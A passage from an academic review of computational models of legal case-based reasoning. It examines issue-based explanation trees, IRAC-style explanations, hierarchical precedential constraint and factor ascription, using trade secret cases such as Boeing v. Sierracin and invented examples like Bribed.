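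CATO's moves still have a place in the middle stage. Bench-Capon and Atkinson invent a case, Restricted, in which the plaintiff took security measures (F6p) and disclosed the information to outsiders (F10d), but bound those outsiders to confidence (F12p). The plaintiff cites *Bryce* on secrecy alone, because Bryce had also taken security measures. The defendant replies that Bryce had made no such disclosures, and the plaintiff answers that the restrictions cancel them. Every move concerns secrecy. (The example leaves out one good reply. Bryce also had a nondisclosure agreement, F4p, which bears on secrecy too and which Restricted lacks.)

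A knockout factor, such as a waiver of confidentiality, settles some issues without a precedent. When an issue has neither a precedent nor a knockout factor, the judges must state their own preference and defend it, for example by appealing to the purposes of the law.

### Bribed, issue by issue

The table sorts the factors of the three invented cases by issue, as Bench-Capon does in the text of the 2021 paper.

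| Issue | Deceived (plaintiff won) | NoMeasures (defendant won) | Bribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | F6p; F24d | F24d | F6p; F16d |
| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | F6p; F10d | F10d | F6p; F10d |
| Did the defendant use improper means? | F26p | F2p | F2p |

Nothing in Bribed favours the defendant on improper means, so nobody contests that issue. Either bribery or deception is enough to establish improper means, so the opponent's complaint that the plaintiff in Bribed was not deceived is irrelevant. The plaintiff need not reply that bribery replaces deception, or that the lack of an outside source (F24d) makes up for the lack of deception.

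The opponent's other distinction, that competitors can reverse-engineer the product (F16d), does matter, because it bears on value. In the debate model, the proponent has two replies. The first is that the plaintiff in Deceived overcame a similar weakness, that the information was obtainable elsewhere (F24d). This reply is still valid because F16d and F24d bear on the same issue. The second reply, that the bribery outweighs F16d, fails because bribery has no bearing on value.

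NoMeasures stops being a counterexample. The plaintiff there also proved bribery, but had taken no measures that could counter F10d on secrecy or F24d on value. The rule correctly predicts that the defendant wins, because the plaintiff proved wrongdoing but had no trade secret. The proponent no longer needs an edited version of Deceived to answer NoMeasures.

Two questions remain, which are whether security measures outweigh disclosures to outsiders on the issue of secrecy, and whether they outweigh reverse-engineerability on the issue of value. Deceived settles the first, because it has the same secrecy factors as Bribed. It can do so because a plaintiff has to win every required issue, so a plaintiff's victory shows how the court must have decided each one. A defendant's victory is less informative, because the plaintiff can lose the case by losing a single issue.

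Only one of the two assumptions in the original debate remains, namely that F16d is no more damaging than F24d. A precedent in which security measures prevailed over F16d would remove that assumption too.

### Mason as a precedent on value

Bench-Capon uses *Mason* for this purpose. As a precedent for the whole case it looks unpromising. The distillery bribed nobody, and Mason complained of a breach of confidence. With the formula from the debate model, the relevant differences are

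D(Mason, Bribed) = {F15p, F21p, F10d}.

Mason had a unique product (F15p), the defendant knew the recipe was confidential, and Mason had not disclosed the recipe to outsiders generally. The defendant's knowledge bears on breach of confidence, and disclosure to outsiders bears on secrecy, so the unique product is the only difference that bears on the issue of value.

Bench-Capon removes this last difference with the reason model, on which the court's stated reason may be only some of the winner's factors. When the Alabama court explained why a recipe that others could duplicate might still be a trade secret, it did not mention that the drink was unique. Bench-Capon concludes that security measures alone outweighed F16d. This would not work for the case as a whole. A reason for Mason's overall win would have to include F21p, since otherwise there was no misappropriation, and Bribed lacks F21p.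 (The paper prints F2p here, but *Mason* involved no bribery. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) gives the same five factors for the case as CATO, and F2p is not among them.)

The court's silence is rather weak evidence, because the drink's uniqueness may have been part of what the court weighed against ease of duplication. *KFC v. Marion-Kay*, which the plaintiff won with only F6p against F16d, would be better evidence, since it does not differ from Bribed on value.

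Security measures also have no obvious connection to value, since locking up a recipe does not make it worth more. Grabmair's model counts F6p only under secrecy. Bench-Capon also counts it under value, arguing that sufficient precautions justify treating the information as valuable. He admits that without this change nothing in Bribed would counter F16d, and the plaintiff would lose.

*KFC* provides some evidence for the change beyond its convenience. If F6p bore only on secrecy, F16d would be the only factor bearing on value in that case too, and the strict rule would require the plaintiff, who in fact won, to lose. But the court may instead have weighed secrecy and ease of copying together and never asked about value separately. The Alabama court's words fit this reading at least as well, since they concern whether the recipe was a trade secret and do not mention value.

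### A tree of issues

To produce explanations automatically, Bench-Capon arranges the issues in an abstract dialectical framework (ADF), a tree of statements in which each statement has its own rules for accepting or rejecting it, given the statements directly below. The top of the tree largely follows IBP's logical model. The table gives four of the lower nodes, with the precedent Bench-Capon cites for each rule. Rules without a cited precedent come from the Restatement of Torts or are defaults.

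| Node | Rules, in order of priority |
|---|---|
| Was the information obtainable elsewhere? | No if F15p (*College*). Yes if F16d, F20d or F24d (*Ferranti*). Otherwise no. |
| Was it valuable? | No if F11d (*Silfen*). Yes if F8p (*Lewis*), F6p (*Mason*) or F15p (*College*). No if it was obtainable elsewhere. Otherwise yes. |
| Did the plaintiff take adequate measures towards outsiders? | Yes if F12p (*Trandes*). No if F10d (*Arco*). Otherwise yes. |
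| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | No if F27d (*Sheets*) or F19d (*Robinson*). Yes if F6p (*Emery*). No if measures towards outsiders were inadequate. Otherwise yes. |

(The published version omits F16d from the rule on obtainability and prints F19d where the rule on secrecy needs F6p. Bench-Capon's worked examples require the readings above.)

At each node, the first rule that applies decides. In Bribed, F16d makes the information obtainable elsewhere, which would defeat the claim that it was valuable, but the rule for F6p comes earlier in the list. F10d would likewise make the measures towards outsiders inadequate, but the rule for F6p again comes first. Both issues are decided for the plaintiff, so the information was a trade secret. If we delete F6p and apply the rules again, both issues are decided for the defendant and the plaintiff loses. The tree therefore supports the claim that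 security measures decide both contested issues.

The same test gives an awkward result for the bribery. Without F2p, nothing in Bribed shows that the defendant did anything wrong, so the plaintiff ought to lose. In the tree as printed, the plaintiff still wins because a node under misappropriation accepts by default that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, even though Bench-Capon writes that the plaintiff has the burden of proving misappropriation. A different default would probably fix this, but the example shows that the outcome can depend on the default in the last line of a node, which no precedent supports.

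### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Bench-Capon explains only the lowest nodes in the tree that have a factor for each side beneath them, because explaining every node would take a long time and mostly cover points that nobody disputed. In Bribed, these nodes are value and secrecy. In NoMeasures, the only such node is the top one, where the plaintiff has shown misappropriation but not a trade secret.

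He presents each contested node in a form that American law schools teach for analysing cases, known as IRAC after its four parts. For value in Bribed it comes out like this:

- **Issue:** Did the information lack value because competitors could learn it by taking the product apart?
- **Rule:** Security measures outweigh the availability of the information (*Mason*).
- **Application:** The product was reverse-engineerable (F16d), but the plaintiff took security measures (F6p).
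- **Conclusion:** The information was valuable.

*Explaining Legal Decisions Using IRAC*, an earlier paper by Bench-Capon, requires the issue to be specific to the case. "Was the information a trade secret?" is too general because it arises in every trade secrets dispute. A good statement of the issue identifies what was unusual about the particular case.

Someone who knows the law can stop after the four parts. Anyone else can ask "So?", which moves up the tree, or "Why?", which moves down it. Asking "So?" about secrecy in Bribed leads to the answer that the information was a trade secret, and then to the answer that the defendant misappropriated it. Asking "Why?" from there leads down through wrongdoing and an illegal act to the bribery. (The paper ends this chain with deception, which belongs to Deceived.)

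### Boeing v. Sierracin

Bench-Capon's fullest example is a real case. Boeing had detailed drawings of its cockpit windows, with about 500 tolerances, dimensions and other specifications. It gave them to Sierracin, a supplier, under more than 270 contracts with a confidentiality clause. In 1984 Boeing moved its orders to a competitor, and Sierracin went on making the windows to sell as spare parts. After a two-month trial, a jury found for Boeing on its trade secrets claim, as Leagle records. (It also found for Sierracin on a counterclaim under antitrust law, which a tree for trade secrets does not cover.)

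In the 2021 paper, the defence relies on Boeing's disclosure of the drawings to outsiders (F10d) and to Sierracin in negotiations (F1d), so the explanation covers two issues. Boeing took adequate measures towards outsiders because it had restricted what they could do with the drawings (F12p), and under *Trandes* such restrictions outweigh disclosure. Sierracin had notice of confidentiality because it knew that the information was confidential (F21p), and under *Laser* that knowledge outweighs disclosure in negotiations.

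An imagined user then asks "So?" about the measures towards outsiders and learns that Boeing had kept the information secret. The user asks "So?" again and learns that the information was a trade secret. Because secrecy alone does not make a trade secret, the user asks "Why?" and learns that the information was also valuable. The user asks "Why?" once more and learns that nobody disputed its value and that the product was unique (F15p). The user also asks "So?" twice about notice of confidentiality, learns that there was a confidential relationship and therefore misappropriation, and stops.

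This is much easier to follow than an older program's explanation of *Boeing*, which Bench-Capon reproduces in the IRAC paper. That explanation covers every element of the claim, including several that both sides accepted, and does not show which elements decided the case.

But the IRAC paper analyses *Boeing* differently. Bench-Capon leaves out the disclosure in negotiations, reasoning that Sierracin was itself one of the outsiders, and adds that Sierracin used restricted materials (F14p). This makes it a case of improper means with only one contested issue. He thus found one contested issue in 2020 and two in 2021, on the same facts. He does warn that the factor analysis is his own, for illustration, and that nobody should rely on it in court.

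The rule from *Trandes* is uncertain for a similar reason. In 2020 Bench-Capon wrote that Trandes had not restricted its disclosures and won because they were too limited to matter. If so, *Trandes* is not evidence that restrictions outweigh disclosure. The 2021 paper adds F12p to the case. The opinion gives some support to both versions, since it describes the disclosure as both limited and made "only in confidence".

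### Why one factor outweighs another

The 2021 explanations state which factor prevailed and cite a precedent. Bench-Capon no longer thought this sufficient when he wrote *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (2023). He writes there that the preference for security measures over reverse-engineerability "is not really enough" to explain *Mason*. The reader also needs to know why the two factors conflict. Security measures protect the information, reverse-engineerability makes it available, and the court has to decide whether the protection was sufficient given the availability. Mason's protection was sufficient because reverse engineering was only a possibility and would have taken time and money.

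He contrasts this with *MBL v. Diekman*, in which the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information (F20d). MBL lost, and Bench-Capon compares its precautions to bolting the stable door after the horse has gone. The 2021 tree does not capture this difference, because its rule for F6p applies before any test of availability.

The point is sensible, but *MBL* is poor evidence for it. MBL also had a nondisclosure agreement that did not specify what was confidential (F5d), and the 2021 tree cites the case for the rule that such an agreement fails. The defendant could have won on confidence alone, whatever the court thought about value. Inferring an answer on value from this outcome repeats IBP's mistake with *National Rejectors* and neglects the separation of issues that Bench-Capon himself recommends.

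Differences of strength also affect factors that look uncontested. In *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) note that the strength of the bribery factor may depend on what the defendant did. If the "bribe" in Bribed was only a generous salary for a former employee, the defendant would surely contest the issue of improper means.

### Could a factor hierarchy repair the debate?

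*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* partly answers the objection by allowing CATO's factor hierarchy to govern substitutions, which would permit the replies that Bench-Capon accepts. But if cancellations rest on the values behind the law, as Prakken and Ratsma suggest, bribery could still cancel reverse-engineerability, the reply that Bench-Capon finds senseless. Prakken and Ratsma could prevent this by requiring that a factor cancel only factors on the same issue.

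Even then, the proponent could win without a single empty reply while defending a decision that no court should make. Suppose a predictor expects a win for the plaintiff who presented the formula at a conference and was then the target of bribery, deception and wiretapping. The proponent cites Deceived. The opponent objects that this plaintiff took no security measures and had made the information public. The proponent replies that this plaintiff had not disclosed the information to outsiders individually, which makes up for the missing measures, and that the plaintiff in Deceived won despite a similar weakness, because the information there was obtainable elsewhere. The first reply stays within the issue of secrecy. CATO's hierarchy permits the second because it puts public disclosure and availability elsewhere under the same abstract factor, information that is known or available.

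Bench-Capon's tree blocks this defence with an explicit rule that disclosure in a public forum defeats secrecy. Prakken and Ratsma could add such a rule to their definitions and require the proponent to win every issue. They would also have to let the proponent cite *Mason* for value and Deceived for secrecy, whereas a debate currently starts from one whole precedent. These changes seem possible, but most of the justification would then come from the issues, and the debate would mainly serve to present it.

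### Tests that weigh everything together

The objection's most doubtful premise is that courts weigh factors only within an issue. Grabmair's program predicted trade secret cases better when strength on one issue could make up for weakness on another. That does not prove the courts were right to decide this way, but a justification most courts would not recognise is of limited use to a litigant.

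The tree makes value and security measures separate requirements, each of which the plaintiff must meet. In a passage of the Restatement that Bench-Capon quotes, they are two of six considerations for deciding whether information is a trade secret. The other four are how far outsiders know it, how far employees know it, how much the owner spent on developing it, and how easily others could acquire or duplicate it.

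Bench-Capon partly allows for this. He writes that a court could resolve the trade secret node by requiring both value and secrecy, by trading one off against the other, or by weighing all the underlying factors together. He uses strict rules throughout because he assumes a mature area of law, where precedents settle every conflict. If a court instead weighs all the trade secret factors together, much of the debate model's procedure is appropriate for that node. The objection then applies only to arguments that cross from trade secret to misappropriation, so it would still exclude bribery as an answer to F16d.

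Some areas of law have only one issue. Bench-Capon's example is whether someone has changed their fiscal domicile, which depends on how long they were abroad and what share of their income they earned there. A long absence can make up for a small share, so he combines the two into one factor, income sufficient given the absence. The weighing still happens, but during factor ascription, so a tree of issues doesn't help a person understand why her absence was too short.

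### Who draws the tree

The outcome can depend on how someone chooses the issues and assigns factors to them. In their 2022 list of factors by issue, Bench-Capon and Atkinson follow Ashley and Brüninghaus in assigning F6p to secrecy only. With that list and the strict rule, F16d is unopposed on value in Bribed, so the defendant wins. With Bench-Capon's own 2021 list, the plaintiff wins. A user who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

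The right tree also varies by jurisdiction. Bench-Capon's explanation of *Boeing* answers "So?" by citing the Restatement, but Washington, where the case arose, had its own statute. Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1981) counts breach of a duty of secrecy as an improper means, whereas the tree treats breach of confidence separately. Under the Act, acquiring a secret can be misappropriation if the defendant had reason to know that someone had used improper means to get it, while the tree always requires that the defendant also used the information. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1995) cited *Boeing* as authority on what a plaintiff must prove under this Act.

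The difference would not have helped Sierracin, which did use the drawings. It could matter to a defendant who bribed an employee but was caught before using what he learned. Under the tree's rules he would win, and the explanation would be clear and well organised but wrong under Washington law. A lawyer could find the error by comparing each node with the statute, which is much harder with a list of 26 factors and their weights.

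### What supports the proposal

Bench-Capon supports the proposal with examples but did not test it on users. He compares his explanations with the features of good explanations in Miller's survey, arguing that they are contrastive because each issue includes a factor for the losing side, and selective because they begin with the decisive points. They also avoid probabilities, which Miller found unsatisfying as explanations. These expectations are reasonable, and law schools' use of IRAC suggests that lawyers would find the form familiar. A litigant without a lawyer, however, might not know when to ask "So?" and when to ask "Why?".

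Bench-Capon also hopes that good explanations will help expose predictions that rest on bias or outdated law. A tree of issues can do this only indirectly, because it derives an outcome from the factors and the rules without examining the predictor. Unlike the debate model, however, the tree cannot be used to defend every prediction. If a predictor predicts a win for the defendant in Bribed and the outcome from the 2021 tree is a win for the plaintiff, the tree cannot explain the predicted outcome. The user then knows that the predictor, the tree or the coding of the facts is wrong, and can check the tree and the coding node by node.

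## Whether issues change what precedents require

Sorting factors by issue makes an explanation easier to follow. It also changes which outcomes precedents require, because a precedent that differs from the focus case on one issue can still settle another. The size of this effect depends partly on whether later courts are bound only by a court's answers to the issues or also by the smaller findings that led to those answers.

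### How many precedents it takes

Each of CATO's 26 factors is either present or absent, which gives 2^26 combinations, about 67 million. Bench-Capon argues that with so many possible cases, a lawyer can easily find a factor that distinguishes a precedent. In his tree of issues, no node has more than five children, so 2^5 = 32 precedents are enough to settle any node. Many nodes need fewer. For example, the node for measures towards outsiders has two children, disclosure to outsiders (F10d) and restrictions on that disclosure (F12p), and only three of the four combinations are possible because the restrictions apply only if there was a disclosure. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree, and notes that IBP used more than 180.

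The two totals exaggerate the difference because one precedent settles many combinations at once, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge in *Precedential Constraint* (2021). Under the result model, Deceived alone forces a plaintiff win in 8,192 combinations, about 0.01% of the total. For the issue of secrecy alone, Bench-Capon and Atkinson list five factors, which give 32 combinations, and Deceived settles eight of them, or a quarter. Working by issue still has a very large advantage.

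A case base with enough cases may still lack rulings on the relevant issues, because courts often leave issues undecided. In *K & G Oil Tool*, the plaintiff proved improper means, so the court did not need to decide whether there had also been a breach of confidence. Even where a court did decide an issue, IBP's case base does not record the ruling.

### Forced by issue, open as a whole

Bench-Capon and Atkinson show the effect on six real cases, all won by plaintiffs. They take the cases in an invented order and use the reason model to test whether the earlier cases force each result.

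| Case | Contested issues | Comparing whole cases | Comparing issue by issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Instruments* | Confidence | Open | Open |
| *Bryce* | Confidence | Forced | Forced |
| *K & G Oil Tool* | Value; improper means | Open | Open |
| *Televation* | Value; secrecy | Open | Value forced, secrecy open |
| *Mason* | Value; confidence | Open | Forced |
| *Boeing* | Secrecy; confidence | Open | Forced |

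In *Mason*, the unique product (F15p) conflicts with reverse-engineerability (F16d) on the issue of value, and the distillery's knowledge that the recipe was confidential (F21p) conflicts with disclosure in negotiations (F1d) on the issue of confidence. *K & G* resolved the first conflict for the plaintiff and *National Instruments* resolved the second for the plaintiff, but no earlier case contained both. A lawyer who compares whole cases can therefore distinguish *K & G* by pointing to F1d, and *National Instruments* by pointing to F16d. An explanation based on whole cases would treat *Mason* as undecided by precedent and would need extra assumptions to defend the result, whereas precedents applied issue by issue require the court to decide for the plaintiff.

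The gain depends on how factors are assigned to issues. Bench-Capon and Atkinson motivate their proposal with a plaintiff who took security measures (F6p) and restricted its disclosures (F12p), against F10d and F16d. F6p outweighs F16d in one precedent and F12p outweighs F10d in another, so the plaintiff should clearly win, but neither precedent alone forces that result. Their own assignment does not solve the problem, because it places F6p only under secrecy, which also makes the plaintiff lose Bribed.

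They also cite as evidence that IBP reached a prediction in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a program that compared whole cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because IBP could explain away contrary precedents, so its predictions do not show that the precedents forced the outcome.

Under the result model, if comparing whole cases forces an outcome, comparing them issue by issue forces it too. If the focus case is at least as strong on all factors together for the side that won the precedent, it is at least as strong for that side on each issue. That side therefore wins the same issues again, and so wins the case. This assumes that the rules from issues to outcome are strict and that someone has recorded who won each issue.

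The reason model can produce the opposite disagreement. If the court in Deceived relied on deception alone, comparing whole cases requires a win even for a deceived plaintiff who took no security measures. This plaintiff is in the same position as the one in NoMeasures, with deception in place of bribery. Under Bench-Capon's tree, however, the plaintiff loses because no factor opposes F10d on secrecy or F24d on value.

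In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all its precedents and never changes its decision against a side because that side's case got stronger. The theorem assumes that the classifier covers every combination of factors, and that each precedent consists of the court's reason and the loser's factors. It describes the whole-case account precisely, but it does not rule out a reason that covers only one of several contested issues. Bench-Capon and Atkinson avoid this problem by including a factor for each contested issue in the reason.

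### Findings between the factors and the issues

Bench-Capon and Atkinson observe that dividing the issues more finely makes precedents force still more outcomes. CATO's hierarchy already contains finer divisions, the abstract factors between the ordinary factors and the issues. Researchers now usually call these intermediate factors. One of them, "questionable means", covers both bribery and deception.

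Flat constraint compares only the ordinary factors and the outcomes of cases. Hierarchical constraint also makes past findings about intermediate factors binding. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, define it for the result model. The precedents force a finding in the focus case if someone has already made that finding there, or if the same finding held in some precedent that meets two conditions:

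1. Everything that supported the finding in the precedent is also present, or forced, in the focus case.
2. Everything that counts against the finding in the focus case, whether present or forced, was also present in the precedent.

Precedents can force intermediate factors and outcomes in this way, but ordinary factors have to come from the facts. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that their definition gives the same results as the flat result model when there are no intermediate factors, so any disagreement between the two comes from the intermediate factors.

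Bribed shows how they can disagree. Suppose a small hierarchy, modelled on CATO's, has two intermediate factors, "questionable means" for the plaintiff and "available elsewhere" for the defendant. Bribery (F2p) and deception (F26p) each support "questionable means". Reverse-engineerability (F16d) and availability from other sources (F24d) each support "available elsewhere". Suppose also that the courts in Deceived and NoMeasures found both intermediate factors present.

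Flat constraint leaves Bribed open, but hierarchical constraint forces a win for the plaintiff:

- The plaintiff in Deceived won with security measures and questionable means. Bribed has the security measures.
- The court in NoMeasures found questionable means on the strength of bribery alone, so the same finding is forced in Bribed.
- The defendant in Bribed can rely on disclosure to outsiders and, at most, on the information being available elsewhere. The plaintiff in Deceived overcame both.

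NoMeasures now helps the plaintiff, although the defendant won that case. Without it in the case base, Bribed would be open again, because no court would have held that bribery amounts to questionable means.

In the debate model, the user had to accept that bribery could replace deception and that F16d was no more damaging than F24d. Here the first assumption comes from a precedent and the second from the hierarchy. The explanation is therefore stronger if courts accept the hierarchy, but otherwise it hides an assumption that the debate would have shown.

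### Two results about a family

In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty defend two results they had proved for the reason model. Both results assume that decision-makers share a hierarchy and give a reason at every step. To compare the accounts, Canavotto and Horty "flatten" each precedent by deleting the intermediate factors and keeping only the ordinary factors behind the final reason.

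The first result is that hierarchical constraint can require an outcome that flat constraint leaves open. In a simplified version of the paper's example, Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive in class. Her mother Jo gives her ice cream, reasoning that good behaviour at home outweighs bad behaviour at school. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks his father Jack for ice cream. Max also behaved well at home and badly at school, so hierarchical constraint requires Jack to agree. Under flat constraint, the precedent establishes only that folding clothes outweighs inattention, so Jack is free to refuse. This supports the view that intermediate findings can affect what a precedent requires, as well as organise an explanation.

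Second, flat constraint can force an outcome that hierarchical constraint leaves open. This time Emma has also handed in her homework, and Jo concludes that Emma behaved well both at school and at home. The flattened reason is again that folding clothes outweighs inattention. If Max folds his clothes and is inattentive but does not hand in his homework, flat constraint requires ice cream. Hierarchical constraint does not, because Jo has never had to weigh good behaviour at home against bad behaviour at school.

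Bench-Capon (2023), in *A Note on Hierarchical Constraints*, discusses both results. Canavotto and Horty report his reply to the second, which is that the flattened reason should include the homework because it neutralised the inattention. Flat constraint would then leave Max's case open as well. Canavotto and Horty answer that homework is an "enabler", which allows another reason to work, and is not itself a reason for ice cream. They admit that the ordinary reason model cannot represent the difference.

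The second result is therefore poor support for flat constraint, since neither side wants Max's case to be forced. It shows the danger of leaving out a fact that removed an obstacle. Someone makes the same mistake by treating deception as the whole reason for Deceived and forgetting that security measures overcame the objections about secrecy and value.

### Whether intermediate findings bind

Bench-Capon accepts that answers to the issues bind later courts, but doesn't accept that intermediate findings do. Issues come from legislation, authoritative commentaries or precedents that lay down a test. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, for instance, the US Supreme Court set out a three-part test for state aid to religious schools, and later courts had to work through its parts. Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors come from the people who built the programs, and that judges might not recognise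 them.

Canavotto and Horty reply that people often agree broadly on intermediate factors, and that ordinary factors depend on such agreement too. But they do not dispute his account of trade secret law, saying they lack the expertise. Prakken and van Woerkom also do not say whether their models fit existing common law. The theorems therefore establish what follows if courts treat intermediate findings as binding, but are not evidence that courts do so.

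Bench-Capon also objects that different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strength. Interrupting a teacher may be worse than not paying attention, so Jack could refuse Max without contradicting Jo. Prakken and van Woerkom answer by turning intermediate factors into dimensions. In their version of the example, making the bed counts as better behaviour at home than folding clothes, but interrupting counts as worse behaviour at school than inattention. The parents may then refuse the second child, though they would have to say yes if that child had only been inattentive, like the first.

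The same change means that Deceived no longer settles Bribed. Deceived shows that a plaintiff can overcome the degree of availability that comes from an outside source, but reverse-engineerability might make information more available than that. Unless a court has compared the two, the explanation again has to state the assumption that it doesn't. Allowing for strength answers Bench-Capon's objection but gives up some of the extra constraint that made the hierarchy attractive.

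### When a new precedent changes the answer

Under flat constraint, a new precedent never removes an outcome that the old ones forced, though it may also force the opposite outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that their 2023 definition lacks this property. In their counterexample, a plaintiff with a trade secret relies on a precedent in which the information was not legitimately obtainable. In the focus case the information is known or available, but no court has decided whether that makes it legitimately obtainable. The precedent forces a win for the plaintiff. A later court then holds that such information is legitimately obtainable and decides for the defendant. The plaintiff in the focus case now has a weakness that the plaintiff in the first precedent did not have, so the win is no longer forced.

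This would not seem strange to lawyers, but the word "forced" is risky in an explanation. The definition treats an undecided point against the plaintiff as if it were absent, so a litigant could think the outcome is more certain than it is. In *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) change how the models represent incomplete information, and prove that in the new versions neither new precedents nor new facts undo a forced outcome. The instability therefore came from one definition and does not count against hierarchies in general.

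The 2023 definition also does not record which precedent forced which finding. Van Woerkom and colleagues recognise that an explanation needs this record. To check the result in Bribed, a lawyer has to know that the finding about bribery comes from NoMeasures and the plaintiff's win comes from Deceived.

Prakken and van Woerkom make a more modest argument for hierarchical constraint that does not depend on what binds a court. They argue that a program that uses intermediate factors to justify decisions should apply them consistently. If it justifies one prediction by treating bribery as questionable means, it should also treat bribery that way in the next case with the same relevant facts. Bench-Capon could accept this, since he too wants intermediate factors in explanations. Requiring consistency would also give users a way to detect a program whose reasons change to fit the predicted winner.

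## Explaining why a factor applies to a case

The accounts so far all assume that somebody has already decided which factors are present. In *Explaining Factor Ascription* (2021), Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that an explanation that starts from this assumption can leave out the point on which the losing side lost. Their main example is *Arco Industries v. Chemcast*, a dispute about grommets (rings that line a hole). The case has three factors, all favouring the defendant: disclosure to outsiders (F10d), a product that could be reverse-engineered (F16d) and information known to competitors (F20d). It follows directly from these that Arco had no trade secret.

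Arco would have learned little from that explanation. It had argued that a patent covered its grommet and that Chemcast's was the same, which in CATO's terms is a claim to a unique product (F15p) and identical products (F18p). The court compared the patent with Chemcast's grommet, found that the grommet lacked a recess the patent described, and rejected the claim. A list of the factors in the case contains none of this, because Arco needs to know why two factors are missing. (A patent also publishes what it covers, which would have been a shorter answer to a claim of secrecy.)

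Sometimes the presence of a factor itself needs explaining. In *Emery v. Marcan*, former employees denied breaching any confidence because they had signed no nondisclosure agreement. But the court held that they knew the information was confidential (F21p), because they had learned it at work while owing their employer a duty of fidelity.

Mumford and colleagues would let the user of Bench-Capon's explanations ask "Why?" about any factor listed and "Why not?" about any factor left out. The second question is harder to support because most of CATO's 26 factors are absent from any given case without dispute, so a program has to identify which absences the parties disputed. Mumford and colleagues do not count how often ascription decides a case, but their examples show that it can.

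### Where a range becomes a factor

Under the Restatement of Torts, courts consider the extent of the measures the owner took to guard the information, which is a matter of degree. CATO represents this range with F19d, F6p or neither factor. *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) uses Adam Rigoni's term "switching points" for the places where a factor starts or stops applying. Courts set these points case by case because ordinary language does not fix them.

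The outcome in Bribed can depend on where the switching point lies. Deceived and Bribed both have F6p, although the plaintiff in Deceived restricted entry by visitors and the plaintiff in Bribed only controlled access to the premises. But Deceived establishes only that restricting visitors is enough for F6p to apply. A court could therefore put the switching point just above controlled access, and Bribed would then have neither F6p nor F19d.

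On Bench-Capon's 2021 tree, the plaintiff establishes both value and secrecy in Bribed only because F6p applies. If the switching point is moved so that F6p no longer applies, the defendant wins, even though the facts and the rules higher up stay the same. Bribed would then also have the same factors as NoMeasures, which the defendant won, except with F16d in place of F24d. An explanation that began with the factors would look equally well supported whether or not F6p applied.

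### Four ways to argue for a factor

Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose four argument schemes for this step. An argument scheme is a standard pattern of argument with a list of questions for testing it.

| Scheme | Why the factor applies | How an opponent can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | The facts fit the factor as people normally use the words | Some further fact makes the case an exception |
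| Switching point | A precedent had the factor, and the new case lies further along the dimension | The new case is so far along that a different factor applies |
| Trade-off | Taken together, two dimensions put the case on the same side of a line as the precedents | The line should run elsewhere |
| Analogy | The situation resembles one in which a court found the factor | The two situations differ in a way that matters |

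The switching-point scheme works well for arguing that a factor applies because the new case is stronger than a precedent. If a court has held that 15 months abroad is a long absence, 17 months is a long absence too. Bench-Capon and Atkinson also use the scheme in reverse, to argue that a factor does not apply because the new case is weaker than the precedent. The defendant in Bribed could argue that F6p does not apply because controlled access is weaker than the visitor restrictions that were enough for F6p in Deceived. This is a poor argument, because Deceived does not show that weaker measures would have failed. The defendant needs a case in which a court refused F6p to a plaintiff whose measures were at least as strict. The plaintiff can exploit this weakness through one of the scheme's test questions, which is whether the new case is close enough to the precedent for the same factor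 to apply.

The example for the trade-off scheme is again a change of fiscal domicile, where income earned abroad can make up for a short absence. It has four invented precedents on whether an absence was sufficient, and a new applicant who has been away for 54 months and earns 20% of her income abroad. The last column of the table is not in the published example.

| Case | Months abroad | Income earned abroad | Absence sufficient? | 3 × income + 5 × months | 7 × income + 10 × months |
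|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowPay | 48 | 20% | No | 300 | 620 |
| HighPay | 6 | 100% | Yes | 330 | 760 |
| Married | 36 | 60% | Yes | 360 | 780 |
| Owner | 60 | 20% | Yes | 360 | 740 |
| New case | 54 | 20% | Disputed | 330 | 680 |

Someone opposing the change of domicile uses the first formula and requires a score of 360, so the applicant fails with 330. She replies that HighPay also scored 330 and passed. If the threshold drops to 330, the formula still fits all four precedents and she passes. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call this a powerful challenge, but her opponent can answer it by treating an income of 100% as a special case.

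A better option, however, is the second formula, which gives income slightly more weight. With a threshold of 700 it fits every precedent, including HighPay, and the applicant fails again. The precedents therefore leave her case open, because each side can choose a linear formula that fits them and supports its position. The scheme is still useful to her, because it reduces the dispute to how many extra months abroad should make up for a lower share of foreign income. The factor "insufficient absence" on its own would have hidden that question.

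Analogy is the hardest of the four to automate. The same applicant has kept a caravan in her old country, and the question is whether this is enough like keeping a house to count as a link with that country. An earlier court held that a timeshare did not count. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, thought that programs would probably never manage such analogies on new facts, because they would need a comprehensive store of common sense. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. A program can now easily propose that a caravan resembles a house, but a court still has to decide whether the resemblance matters for tax.

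### A hybrid for the right to a fair trial

The schemes help people argue about a factor once they know the relevant facts. SMILE was meant to find those facts in long texts, but *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* reports that using its factors lowered the accuracy of outcome predictions from over 90% to below 70%. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon have tried again with newer text models, using cases on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial.

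*Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) describes a system with two layers. Machine learning identifies which factors apply to a case, and an abstract dialectical framework, the kind of tree Bench-Capon used for trade secrets, derives the outcome from them. In this tree, the state complied with Article 6 only if it satisfied all five issues: a fair hearing, a public hearing, a reasonable time, the presumption of innocence and the minimum rights of the defence. The tree has 18 intermediate factors and 34 leaf factors below the issues. For example, there were no unreasonable delays if the applicant was responsible for the delays or if they were justified.

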